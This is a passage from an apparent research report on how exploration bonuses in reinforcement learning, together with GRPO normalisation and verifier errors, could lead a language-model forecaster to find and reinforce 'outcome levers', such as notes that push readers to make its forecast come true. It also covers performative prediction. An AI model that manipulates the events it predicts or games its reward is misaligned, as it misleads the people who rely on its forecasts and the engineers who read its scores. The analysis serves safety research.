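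A curiosity model that predicted hourly ticket sales would give a different result. If a note multiplied sales, the model's predictions would be badly wrong the first few times the forecaster wrote one, so the forecaster would earn a bonus for writing it. By the time the model had learned the note's effect, the forecaster might have sampled it often enough for the Brier reward to reinforce it.

*Surprise-minimising* agents reverse the sign of the curiosity reward, so they receive more for observations that their model rates as likely. One such reward is $\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to observation $x$. In the concert example, this reward averages −0.69 without the note and −0.20 with it if the model is accurate, so it would add to the incentive to use the note. Another common forecasting score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the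 actual outcome. A forecaster trained on that score is already a surprise-minimising agent whose only observation is the event.

*Empowerment* is a measure of how much control an agent has over what happens next. The usual definition is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry about the resulting situation $S'$:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S').$$

If none of the notes affects ticket sales, the forecaster's empowerment over the concert is zero. Adding the note that raises the chance to 95% increases empowerment to about 0.21 bits, and also adding one that cuts the chance to 5% would increase it to about 0.71 bits. An empowerment bonus therefore directly rewards a forecaster for gaining influence over events, for example by finding a larger audience. The Brier reward would then encourage the forecaster to use that influence to make events predictable.

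### Novelty bonuses for language models

Two long responses are almost never identical, so a table of counts would treat nearly everything a language model writes as new. Curiosity and random network distillation handle such variety better, but they need additional networks, which makes large-scale training more complicated. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) avoids them by using the model's hidden states, the numerical vectors it computes as it processes text. If $\phi$ is the vector for a response and $\Lambda$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over earlier responses, plus a small constant matrix, the standard form of this bonus is

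$$\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}.$$

The bonus is large when the vector points in a direction that few earlier responses share. If each response's vector had length 1 and pointed in one of several perpendicular directions, the bonus would be almost exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted only final answers, because the models they studied gave fewer than 50 different answers to a maths question on average, even over many attempts. An answer $a$ to question $x$ earns a bonus of $\min\{1, 1/\sqrt{N(x,a)}\}$, where $N$ is how often the model has given it. This bonus helped models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve their test results. Subtracting a constant from it worked better. With a constant of 0.5, for example, the bonus is positive until the model has given an answer four times, and negative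 after that.

A forecaster's final answer is a probability, so a bonus based on answer counts would encourage a model that habitually says 50% to try other forecasts, such as 95%, more often. Forecasting 95% is one of the two changes needed for the concert lever. Suppose one rollout in 500 contains the note, and the bonus raises the frequency of 95% forecasts from one in 1,000 to one in 20. If the two occur independently, rollouts with both become 50 times as common, at one in 10,000. This happens even though the bonus doesn't depend on the note or on ticket sales.

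In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used random coin flips to estimate pseudo-counts for a response's text. At every visit to a situation, their program draws a random label of +1 or −1, and a network learns to predict it. The network's best prediction is the average of the labels so far. This average is +1 or −1 after one visit. After $N$ visits its expected square is $1/N$, so after 100 visits it is typically about 0.1 in size. Using 20 coins per visit makes the estimate steadier. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 42.2% with one training algorithm and from 42.2% to 44.9% with another.

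The derivation assumes that nothing outside the text can change during a task. This is reasonable for maths, but a forecaster's readers may react to what it writes. A bonus that counts only text treats a forecaster's note as familiar after many uses, regardless of what happens to ticket sales.

### Curiosity-Driven Exploration

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) also began with counts in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration). They converted each response's hidden states into a short code and counted how often each code occurred. Most responses ended up with the same or neighbouring codes, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another. They then used two signals from the training process instead.

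The first is the *perplexity bonus*, which pays the model for responses that it considers unlikely. For a response $o$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$, it is

$$B_{\text{actor}}(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(o_t\mid o_{<t},q).$$

This is the logarithm of perplexity as researchers usually define it. Its average over possible next tokens is the entropy from the previous section. At a given step, an entropy bonus is the same whichever token the model samples, but the perplexity bonus is larger for rarer tokens.

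Paying this bonus without a limit could lead the model to write strange but useless text. Dai and colleagues therefore limited it to a fraction of the task reward $r$:

$$\tilde r(q,o) = r(q,o) + \omega_t\min\!\left(\frac{|r(q,o)|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B_{\text{actor}}(q,o)\right).$$

They set $\kappa$ to 3 and $\alpha$ to 1, and reduced the weight $\omega_t$ during training. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then at $\omega_t=1$ the bonus can raise these to at most 1.33 and −0.67, so an unusual wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one. Less expected correct answers receive more reward, and the most confident wrong answers receive the least.

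This bonus gives little reward for an action that changes the outcome. Suppose a model begins a sales note in only one response in 1,000 but then writes it fluently. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the rare choice adds 6.9 divided by 1,000 to the bonus, or about 0.007. Odd phrasing throughout the response could add much more without affecting any ticket buyers.

The constant 1 in the Brier reward $1-(p-y)^2$ has no effect on ordinary training, but it changes the cap on the bonus, which depends on the reward's distance from zero. If the forecaster says 95% and the concert sells out, the largest possible bonus is 0.33 with the 1 and 0.0008 without it. Leaving out the 1 therefore removes almost all of the bonus for a successful lever and allows the largest bonuses for the worst forecasts.

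The other signal comes from a *critic*, a model that predicts how much reward a partly written response will eventually earn. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads, and in some runs trained each on a different random half of the rollouts. The *critic-disagreement bonus* is the standard deviation of the $K$ heads' predictions:

$$B_{\text{critic}} = \operatorname{std}\big(\hat V_1,\dots,\hat V_K\big).$$

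Training adds $\omega_t\min(|A_t|/\kappa,\ \alpha B_{\text{critic}})$ to each token's advantage $A_t$, much as Cheng and colleagues did with entropy.

Dai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this disagreement approaches a constant multiple of the hidden-state bonus above as data accumulate. In their experiments, the disagreement fell steadily during training, as a count bonus would.

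Because the critic learns from rewards, the disagreement among its heads can depend on what a response achieves. Suppose that after the start of a sales note, three of four heads predict a reward of 0.75, while the fourth has learned from a successful example and predicts 0.95. The standard deviation is about 0.087. With $\omega_t=1$ and the values used for four heads, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\kappa=3$, the bonus is 0.043. This would raise the successful note's advantage from 0.22 to about 0.26, and a failed note's from −0.57 to about −0.53. The bonus disappears when all the heads predict the note's effect correctly.

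Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comparison within groups of rollouts | 48.2% |
| The same with the perplexity bonus | 50.6% |
| Training with an ordinary critic | 46.5% |
| Disagreement bonus, 2 heads | 46.6% |
| Disagreement bonus, 4 heads | 48.5% |
| Disagreement bonus, 16 heads | 48.6% |

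With the perplexity bonus, the model also remained more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, so low confidence was still a useful warning sign. In ordinary training, this difference gradually disappeared. These gains are modest, and maths tests can't show whether either bonus would help a forecaster find an action that changes the outcome being predicted.

### When the novelty wears off

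Most of these bonuses are temporary. They shrink as counts grow, prediction models improve and critics come to agree, and engineers may also switch them off. Dai and colleagues compared four schedules for the weight of the perplexity bonus. Keeping it constant gave 48.2%, no better than training without the bonus. Two gradual reductions gave 48.7% and 49.7%, and keeping the weight high before abruptly ending the bonus gave 50.6%.

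The last schedule would suit an outcome lever, as would an entropy coefficient that falls during training. Once the bonus ends, an odd phrase that doesn't improve the forecast earns no extra reward, although training won't necessarily remove it if it does no harm. The concert lever still earns 0.20 more than an honest forecast. A temporary bonus can therefore have a lasting effect if it leads the model to sample the lever often enough for the task reward to reinforce it.

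### Gaming the bonus itself

A model can also learn to raise an intrinsic reward without getting better at the task. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems and rewarded it only for confidence in its own text, using one of four measures. One measure was the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote, which is the perplexity bonus with its sign reversed.

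With all four measures, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, because shorter responses scored as more confident. A model rewarded for passing tests still wrote about 5,300 tokens. Accuracy under the confidence rewards rose at first, to 16.6% in the best case, but then stalled or fell. With one measure it fell to 9.3% by step 200, whereas the model rewarded for passing tests had reached 15.4% at step 100. The confidence rewards had made the models more confident in both correct and incorrect programs.

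Novelty bonuses can also fail by encouraging strange text. Zhang and colleagues filter out the bonus when a model produces meaningless repetition, unnecessary code or rare characters only to earn it. Song and colleagues guard against "bonus hacking" by letting their bonus directly change the probability of the reasoning but not that of the final answer.

None of these behaviours is an outcome lever. The programming model's short responses raised its measured confidence but did not affect which programs would pass the tests. An engineer can detect this gaming by checking the task score without the bonus, and can remove the incentive by removing the bonus. But the damage may outlast the bonus. When Jin and colleagues took one model from step 105 and rewarded it for passing tests for another 40 steps, its accuracy reached only 12.0%.

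A forecaster that had found an action that changes the outcome would pass the same check, because its Brier score would be better even without the bonus. Capping the bonus wouldn't reduce this gain, and an engineer who looked only at the score could easily conclude that exploration had produced a better forecaster.

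## How a rare action is found, reinforced, and then spreads or fades

For a forecaster to regularly take an action that changes the outcome it is predicting, it first has to try the action, the update that follows has to make the action noticeably more likely, and training on other questions must not reverse that increase. An exploration bonus helps directly with the first condition and only partly with the other two.

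### The chance of producing it at all

If each rollout contains the lever with probability $p$, independently of the others, one rollout misses it with probability $1-p$ and all $N$ rollouts miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one appearance is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Suppose each training step uses 2,048 rollouts, for example 16 for each of 128 questions.

| Starting probability | Appears in a step of 2,048 rollouts | Appears in a step of 20,480 rollouts |
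|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 87% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18.5% | 87% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.0% | 18.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Making the rare action ten times as likely has almost the same effect on the chance of finding it as sampling ten times as many rollouts. This is because, when the action's probability $p$ is small, that chance depends almost entirely on $Np$, where $N$ is the number of rollouts. But ten times as many rollouts take about ten times as much computing, whereas an exploration bonus or a higher sampling temperature adds little. Once the action has appeared, training usually averages the update over the batch, so a tenfold rise in $p$ makes the action's share of that average ten times as large, while a larger batch leaves its share the same.

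The formula assumes that the lever is equally likely on every question. If the model writes its sales note on only one question in 100, and only 1% of the time on those questions, the overall rate is still one in 10,000 and the chance per step is almost the same, at 17%. If it writes the note every time on one question in 10,000, the chance falls to 1.3%. All 16 rollouts for that question then contain the note, so training has no rollout without it for comparison.

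Most maths and coding runs reward each answer with 1 or 0, and a group in which every answer earns the same reward produces no update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate from the recorded difficulty of 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a figure of 69% in a run with groups of four. Forecasters rarely have this problem, because even forecasts of 48% and 52% earn slightly different Brier rewards. Training therefore keeps updating a forecaster when no answer in the group includes the action that changes the outcome. Those updates favour the ordinary forecasts that scored best, and they can make that action rarer before the model has ever produced it.

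The remedy in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* is to give every wrong answer an advantage of −1, even when the whole group is wrong. This shifts probability from what the model has just tried to everything else. With groups of four it improved the final score by 45.4 percentage points, and with groups of eight the difference was about four points. A forecaster rewarded with $-(p-y)^2$, with no group average subtracted, would behave similarly because its reward is never positive. Nearly every response it tried would become less likely, and untried responses, including actions that change the outcome, would become more likely.

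### Why rare actions start slowly

The simplest model of training gives each response $a$ its own score $\theta(a)$ and makes its probability proportional to $e^{\theta(a)}$, an arrangement called a *softmax*. For this case, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use the gradient

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big),$$

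where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. A lever with a probability of one in 10,000 that earns 0.20 more than average has a gradient of only 0.00002. A rise in its score also changes its probability in proportion to what that probability already is, so the smallness of $p$ counts twice. With one honest response and one lever that earns $\Delta$ more, the lever's probability grows at the rate

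$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\Delta\, p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The table shows how long the concert lever would take to reach half of all responses, with $\Delta=0.20$ and the step size of 0.4 that Mei and colleagues use in their proofs.

| Starting probability | Updates needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 680 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | 6.3 million |

The first doubling takes about half of each wait, and growth then speeds up sharply. These counts don't apply to language models, which have no separate score for each response and usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales small gradients. The useful result is the ratio between waits. A bonus that makes the lever ten times as common at the start shortens the wait about tenfold.

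A competing action can delay the growth of the best one. Mei and colleagues simulated three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting from a policy that chose the worst one 94% of the time. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 updates. With those two percentages swapped, it needed more than 7,000. The second-best action became dominant first, which left the best action with a small probability and an advantage of only about 0.1.

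Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain how a habit can defend itself. Actions worse than the habit lower the average reward, so the habit scores above average. The model chooses the habit almost every time, so its score rises at nearly full speed while the rare better action hardly moves. With three actions, and a policy that nearly always chooses the second-best, the best action gains on it only if

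$$\frac{\pi(\text{best})}{\pi(\text{worst})} \ge \frac{r(\text{second})-r(\text{worst})}{2\,\big(r(\text{best})-r(\text{second})\big)}.$$

In the concert example, the lever earns 0.95, the honest forecast earns 0.75, and a 95% forecast without the note earns 0.55. The right-hand side is 0.5, so the lever must be at least half as common as the 95% forecast without the note.

A bonus that encourages bold forecasts will usually leave the lever far short of this. In the earlier example, a bonus for rare final answers raised bold forecasts to one in 20 and the lever to one in 10,000. If the bonus then ended and training followed the exact gradient for these three responses, the lever would fall to about one in 700,000 before rising. Without the bonus, it would have started at one in 500,000 and fallen to about one in 37 million. The bonus leaves the lever about 50 times as common as it would have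 been, but most of the extra exploration produces failures that strengthen the honest habit.

An entropy bonus that stays on during training changes the gradient as well as the starting point. It adds $-\tau\log\pi(a)$ to each response's reward. If a response that changes the outcome being predicted has a probability of one in 10,000 and $\tau=0.05$, the bonus is 0.46, more than twice the response's own gain of 0.20. A useless response that is equally rare gets the same bonus. Mei and colleagues regard the entropy bonus mainly as an aid to optimisation.

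The bonus speeds up optimisation. Without it, the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates, and no better rate is possible with ordinary step sizes. With it, the policy converges exponentially fast to the optimum for reward plus bonus. Mei and colleagues also analyse a method that trains with the bonus and then switches it off. Whatever the starting policy, the second stage begins with the best action at least as likely as any other. Their bound on the length of the first stage contains the factor $e^{1/\tau}$, which is about 150 for a bonus weight of $\tau=0.2$ and nearly 500 million for $\tau=0.05$. So, at least in this analysis, a rare action becomes likely quickly only if the bonus is fairly large.

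Mei and Osband keep the objective but multiply each term of the update by a weight that depends on the action's advantage times its *surprisal*, $-\log\pi(a)$. As a result, rare successes count almost fully and rare failures hardly count. In the limiting version, which discards every negative advantage, the time needed to stop favoring a bad action grows only with the logarithm of how rare the best action was. The guarantee fails when several situations share parameters, but in a test with a small neural network, the method still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary gradient.

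Such an update would help a rare lever, but their analysis uses exact average rewards and so avoids a problem that arises in forecasting. A 95% forecast made without the note scores 0.25 better than an honest 50% forecast when the concert sells out and 0.65 worse when it doesn't. If an update kept single lucky outcomes and discarded the failures, the model would learn to be overconfident well before it learned to use the note.

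### What comparison within a group adds

The most common way to train language models on checked answers is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Like the group comparison described earlier, it subtracts the group's mean reward, but it then divides by the group's standard deviation. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. As *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives, each success then has the advantage

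$$\frac{1-k/G}{\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

A single success has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, so the rarer the success within its group, the harder the update pushes towards it.

| Group size | Advantage of a lone success with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.6 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 7.9 | 0.98 |

Each of the 15 failures in a group of 16 has an advantage of only −0.26. Programs differ slightly in how they compute the standard deviation. *SPPO* (2026) corrects for the small sample, which gives the one success an advantage of 3.75 instead of the 3.9 in the table.

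The update for the whole group is smaller than the advantage of 3.9 suggests, because only one rollout in 16 receives that advantage. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the update equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average directions that favour successes and failures. The standard deviation is 0.24 for one success in 16 and 0.5 for an even split. If the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the multiplier is its square, which is 0.06 for one success in 16 and 0.25 for an even split. In their simulation of 6,000 problems, training with the division improved performance on the hardest problems, while training without it stalled on them.

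Division doesn't fix the slow start, however. When $p$ is small, a group contains a success with probability about $Gp$, so the average push is about $p\sqrt{G-1}$. For groups of 16, this is roughly four times the push without division, but it is still proportional to $p$. An infinitely large group would give a push of about $\sqrt p$, which is 100 times $p$ for a lever with $p = 1/10{,}000$. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a group would need at least 12,500 rollouts to get 90% of that push.

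Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the difference in size between a forecaster's wins and losses. Suppose 15 rollouts forecast 50% and earn 0.75, and one forecasts 95%. If the concert sells out, that one earns 0.25 more than the others. If it doesn't, it earns 0.65 less. After the division, these become +3.9 and −3.9.

| The one unusual rollout in 16 | Average advantage without division | With division |
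|---|---|---|
| Note and a 95% forecast | +0.19 | +3.5 |
| 95% forecast without the note | −0.19 | 0 |

With division, the bold forecast without a note loses nothing on average when the event has a 50% chance, and it gains at any higher chance. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* removes the division because dividing shrinks the rare, large penalties that teach a forecaster not to be overconfident. Ye and colleagues trained otherwise identical forecasters with and without division. Division made both the Brier score and the logarithmic score progressively worse, whichever one the training used, and barely changed accuracy. The model's stated probabilities had become too extreme.

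The same change probably makes an outcome lever easier to find. The lever combines a bold forecast with a note, and under division the model keeps making bold forecasts, whose failures no longer reinforce honest forecasting. This is an inference, because Ye and colleagues trained on questions that had already resolved. But Han and colleagues use GRPO with a Brier reward on events that are still undecided, where a lever could in principle increase the reward.

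### When luck hides the gain

The concert note has an unusually large effect. If a note raises the chance of a sellout from 50% to only 55%, and the forecaster states 55%, the forecaster's expected reward rises from 0.75 to 0.7525. The reward for a single rollout is about 0.80 if the concert sells out and about 0.70 if it doesn't, so one concert gives almost no evidence about whether the note helped.

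The table compares three notes, assuming that the other rollouts all forecast 50% and that each appearance of a note has an independent outcome. The fourth column gives how many times a note must appear before its average gain is twice its standard error, a common threshold for separating an effect from luck. The last column converts this into training steps of 2,048 rollouts, assuming the lever stays at one in 10,000 rollouts and the update is without division.

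| Chance with the note | Average gain | Standard deviation of one reward | Appearances needed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4 | 20 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 84 | 410 |
| 55% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1,600 | 7,700 |

Training updates the model after every batch, often before there is statistically significant evidence that an action works. The probability of an action with a weak effect therefore drifts largely by chance, with only a slight upward trend, and a few early failures may make the action too rare to recover. An action with a strong effect has a good chance of success each time it is tried. Exploration therefore favours actions with large, obvious effects on events over those with subtle effects, unless the subtle ones are common from the start.

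Dividing by the standard deviation also helps the weak lever. When the note is the only unusual rollout in its group, it wins 55% of the time and loses 45%, by equal amounts, so about 400 appearances would be enough. In a real group, the honest forecasts vary, so a forecast of 55% wouldn't stand out.

Because the rollouts in a group share the outcome of a live event, as described earlier, the gain is even harder to see. If one rollout writes the note, another that forecasts 95% without writing it earns the same reward.

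### When rewarded errors take over

A lever that has been found and reinforced still has to compete with honest ways of earning reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a simpler version of this contest. An automatic checker accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Both earn 1, and rejected answers earn 0. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. For each kind of answer, let $\bar s$ be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make answers of that kind more likely. Write $G$ for correct answers, $H$ for hacks and $N$ for rejected ones. Under exact gradient training, the hacks' share grows if and only if

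$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)\;+\;q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2 \;>\;0.$$

The first term, which the paper calls *correctness-to-hack leakage*, measures whether learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also teaches the model to prefer hacks over correct answers. It can be positive or negative. In a forecaster, it might be positive if good forecasts tended to come with long, persuasive explanations, because rewarding those forecasts would also make sales notes more likely, and negative if good forecasts came from careful searching that left no room for a note.

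The second term is *hack bias*. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to how often the model already produces them, so this term is never negative. It grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same, creating a feedback loop in which a larger share of hacks favours further growth. But for a lever used one time in 10,000, hack bias is close to zero, so early growth in this model depends almost entirely on leakage.

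If there is one answer of each kind, each with its own score, the first term equals −1 and the second equals $2q$. The hacks' share then grows only if it is above one half, so a rare hack that gets no more reward than a correct answer becomes rarer. The concert lever gets more reward than an honest forecast, which gives it an extra source of growth that the condition leaves out.

Moya and colleagues simulated a policy whose responses share features, which makes different leakage possible. When the hacked share started at 0.3, that share and the reward rose together, while the rate of correct answers rose and then fell. The rate of correct answers fell throughout when the hacked share started at 0.5, and was still rising at the end of the recorded training when it started at 0.1.

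They also trained a 500-million-parameter language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. They first trained the model on examples, of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% were answers the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The paper's correction, based on auditing some accepted answers, largely prevented this. Because copying the hint was as common as answering correctly from the beginning, the experiment shows how a shortcut that is already common takes over, but it does not measure how often training would discover a rare one.

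### One set of parameters for many questions

The multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues shows how training on some questions affects behaviour on others. Each of its 64 problems multiplies two digits from 2 to 9, and an answer is any of the 100 strings from "00" to "99". With so few possibilities, the researchers could calculate the probability of every answer to every problem at each training step, so these measurements had no sampling error. The model has about 100,000 parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained it to give the right answer at different rates on different problems, and included a small share of wrong answers that the checker would later accept.

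For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Their main measure, the hack share, is the chance that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over problems. It was 0.128 before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it was 0.025 when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, and 0.160 when it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

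The fall to 0.025 was consistent across the ten random seeds, but the rise to 0.160 was not. With the shared wrong answer, the ten final hack shares ranged from 0.02 to 0.56. Their median was 0.11, below the starting value, so the higher mean is due in large part to one extreme run. The results also depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

| Training method | Change in hack share, answer accepted on one problem | Change, same answer accepted on all 64 |
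|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Adam, 0.001 (used for the main result) | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +0.21 | +0.87 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −0.10 | +0.66 |

In every row, the widely accepted answer ends up more common than the narrowly accepted one. Whether either rises above its starting level depends on the training method. At a learning rate of 0.01, even the narrowly accepted answer became more common, but true accuracy fell to 27.5%.

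The difference arises because the problems share parameters, so training on one problem makes a wrong answer more or less likely on the others. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the universally accepted answer became rarer, and accuracy was 95.9%.

Li and colleagues derive an approximate rule that the push from other problems favours a wrong answer when the checker accepts a share of its occurrences that exceeds the model's overall pass rate. The exact version also weights each problem by how strongly its updates affect the others. The pass rate rises during training, so the same hack may grow early and shrink later. In a further experiment, the starting model gave the wrong answer about equally often on every problem, and training eventually suppressed that answer even when the checker accepted it on half of the problems. Li and colleagues caution that the rule covers only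 part of the total effect and that the rest was about as large.

These results support the earlier inference that an action that changes the outcome should become more common if it works on many questions and fade if it works on few. No one has tested this with forecasters. A note urging readers to help make the forecast come true might be widely useful, since it could work on any question where readers influence the event.

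The Brier score gives this inference a rough threshold. Suppose every event has a 50% chance without the note, and the model uses the note and forecasts $f$ equally often on all questions. Compared with forecasting 50% without the note, its expected score improves by $(f-0.5)^2$ where the note raises the chance to $f$, and worsens by the same amount where the note has no effect. Using the note on every question therefore improves the average score only if it works on more than half of them, however strong its effect is. A bonus that leads the model to use the note on questions where it doesn't work adds to the pressure against it.

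Two things could help an action survive when it changes the outcome on fewer questions. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards removes the average penalty for a lone bold forecast on a coin-flip event, so failures on other questions would discourage the action much less. A capable model can also learn to write the note only on the questions where it helps, which avoids failures on the rest. Li and colleagues' model could share only an identical two-digit string between problems, so their experiment can't show how readily a large language model would learn either a general method of influence or when to use it.

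## How varied forecasts reveal that a forecast changes the event

The concert forecaster needed a note separate from its forecast to sell tickets. When readers react to the stated probability, the forecast itself can affect the outcome, and a forecaster can discover this effect by giving different forecasts for similar events. Ordinary supervised training misses the effect because it treats each outcome as if it would have been the same whatever the forecast.

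### Accuracy and influence

Suppose an event has probability $f(p)$ once the forecaster has stated $p$. Leaving out the constant 1 used earlier, the expected reward is minus the expected Brier score:

$$J(p) = -\big(p-f(p)\big)^2 - f(p)\big(1-f(p)\big).$$

Its derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = \underbrace{2\big(f(p)-p\big)}_{\text{accuracy}} + \underbrace{(2p-1)\,f'(p)}_{\text{influence}}.$$

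The accuracy term moves the forecast towards the event's current probability. The influence term is the change in reward from changing the event. If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, this term raises forecasts that are above 50% and lowers those below it, since both changes make the outcome more certain. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) derives the same split for prediction models in general.

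Supervised training computes only the accuracy term. Once the outcome $y$ is known, the training program calculates how a slightly different forecast would have changed the score if the outcome had stayed the same. The result is $2(y-p)$, which averages $2(f(p)-p)$. A policy gradient instead compares the rewards of sampled forecasts. Each reward includes the readers' reaction, so the average update contains both terms even though the program is not given $f$. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson draw the same distinction between differentiating the score of the observed outcome, which leads to accurate forecasts, and using policy gradients, which lead to the forecast with the best expected score.

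Suppose a model predicts A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and each prediction comes true when made. Its training data are then 70% A and 30% B, so training it to copy those data leaves the shares unchanged, even if B is easier to predict. Training it by reward would shift it towards B if B earned a higher score. *Predictors as Agents*, a post about models trained only to predict, originally argued that such a model would steer events towards whichever self-fulfilling prediction was easiest to get right, but its author later retracted the argument.

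### A worked case

Let the event's probability be

$$f(p) = 0.5 + a(p-0.5),$$

where $a$ measures how strongly readers respond. The expected reward is then

$$J(p) = -0.25 + (2a-1)(p-0.5)^2.$$

With $a=0.8$, a forecast of 60% gives the event a 58% chance.

| Forecast | Event's resulting chance | Accuracy term | Influence term | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
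| 60% | 58% | −0.04 | +0.16 | −0.244 |
| 75% | 70% | −0.10 | +0.40 | −0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | −0.20 | +0.80 | −0.10 |

A supervised learner follows the accuracy term back to 50% and scores −0.25. A learner that follows both terms moves away from 50% until it reaches 100%, where it scores −0.10. By symmetry, it could also end at 0%. Its forecast of 100% is wrong, because the event then has a 90% chance.

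At exactly 50% both terms are zero, so the average update doesn't move the forecast, but random variation does. If a few forecasts of 60% happen to come true, the learner's average forecast may rise to 51%, and the influence term then pushes it further. Training also favours a wider spread of forecasts, because 40% and 60% both score −0.244 here, slightly better than 50% does. If readers didn't respond, both would score −0.26 and training would narrow the spread.

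When $a$ is below 0.5, the loss in accuracy is greater than the gain from influence, so 50% is the best forecast. This holds only if the event has a 50% chance to begin with. Suppose instead that an honest forecast is 60% and readers respond weakly, so that $f(p)=0.6+0.3(p-0.6)$. At 60%, the accuracy term is zero but the influence term is +0.06. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 67.5%, which raises the event's chance to only about 62%.

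Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, readers could respond to forecasts in a way that makes the only accurate forecast score worse than an inaccurate one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how responses vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it expresses complete certainty. In their simulations with a score equivalent to the Brier score, errors larger than 5–10% were common.

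### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies what happens when engineers repeatedly publish a model's predictions and retrain it on the outcomes. A prediction is *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the outcomes it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other prediction would score better, counting each prediction's effect on outcomes. In the worked case, a forecast of 50% is stable but not optimal, while 100% is optimal but not stable because retraining would lower it to 90%. As *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes, a prediction can be either one without being the other, but an optimal prediction never scores worse than a stable one.

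Each round of retraining in the worked case multiplies the forecast's distance from 50% by 0.8. A forecast of 90% becomes 82%, then about 76%, and about 54% after ten rounds. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives a general condition for this convergence, which compares how sensitive outcomes are to the model with how sharply curved the loss is. For the Brier score and this response, the condition is that $a$ is below 1.

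Sometimes no stable forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the forecast is 90%, these patients get the extra care and their risk falls to 20%, but if the forecast is 20%, they don't get it and their risk is 90%. Full retraining would alternate between the two forecasts, and gradient descent fluctuates around the threshold. The forecast that maximises reward is exactly 70%, which also maximises deaths because the hospital withholds the extra care and the risk stays at 90%. Its expected Brier score is 0.13, where lower is better, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast above 70%.

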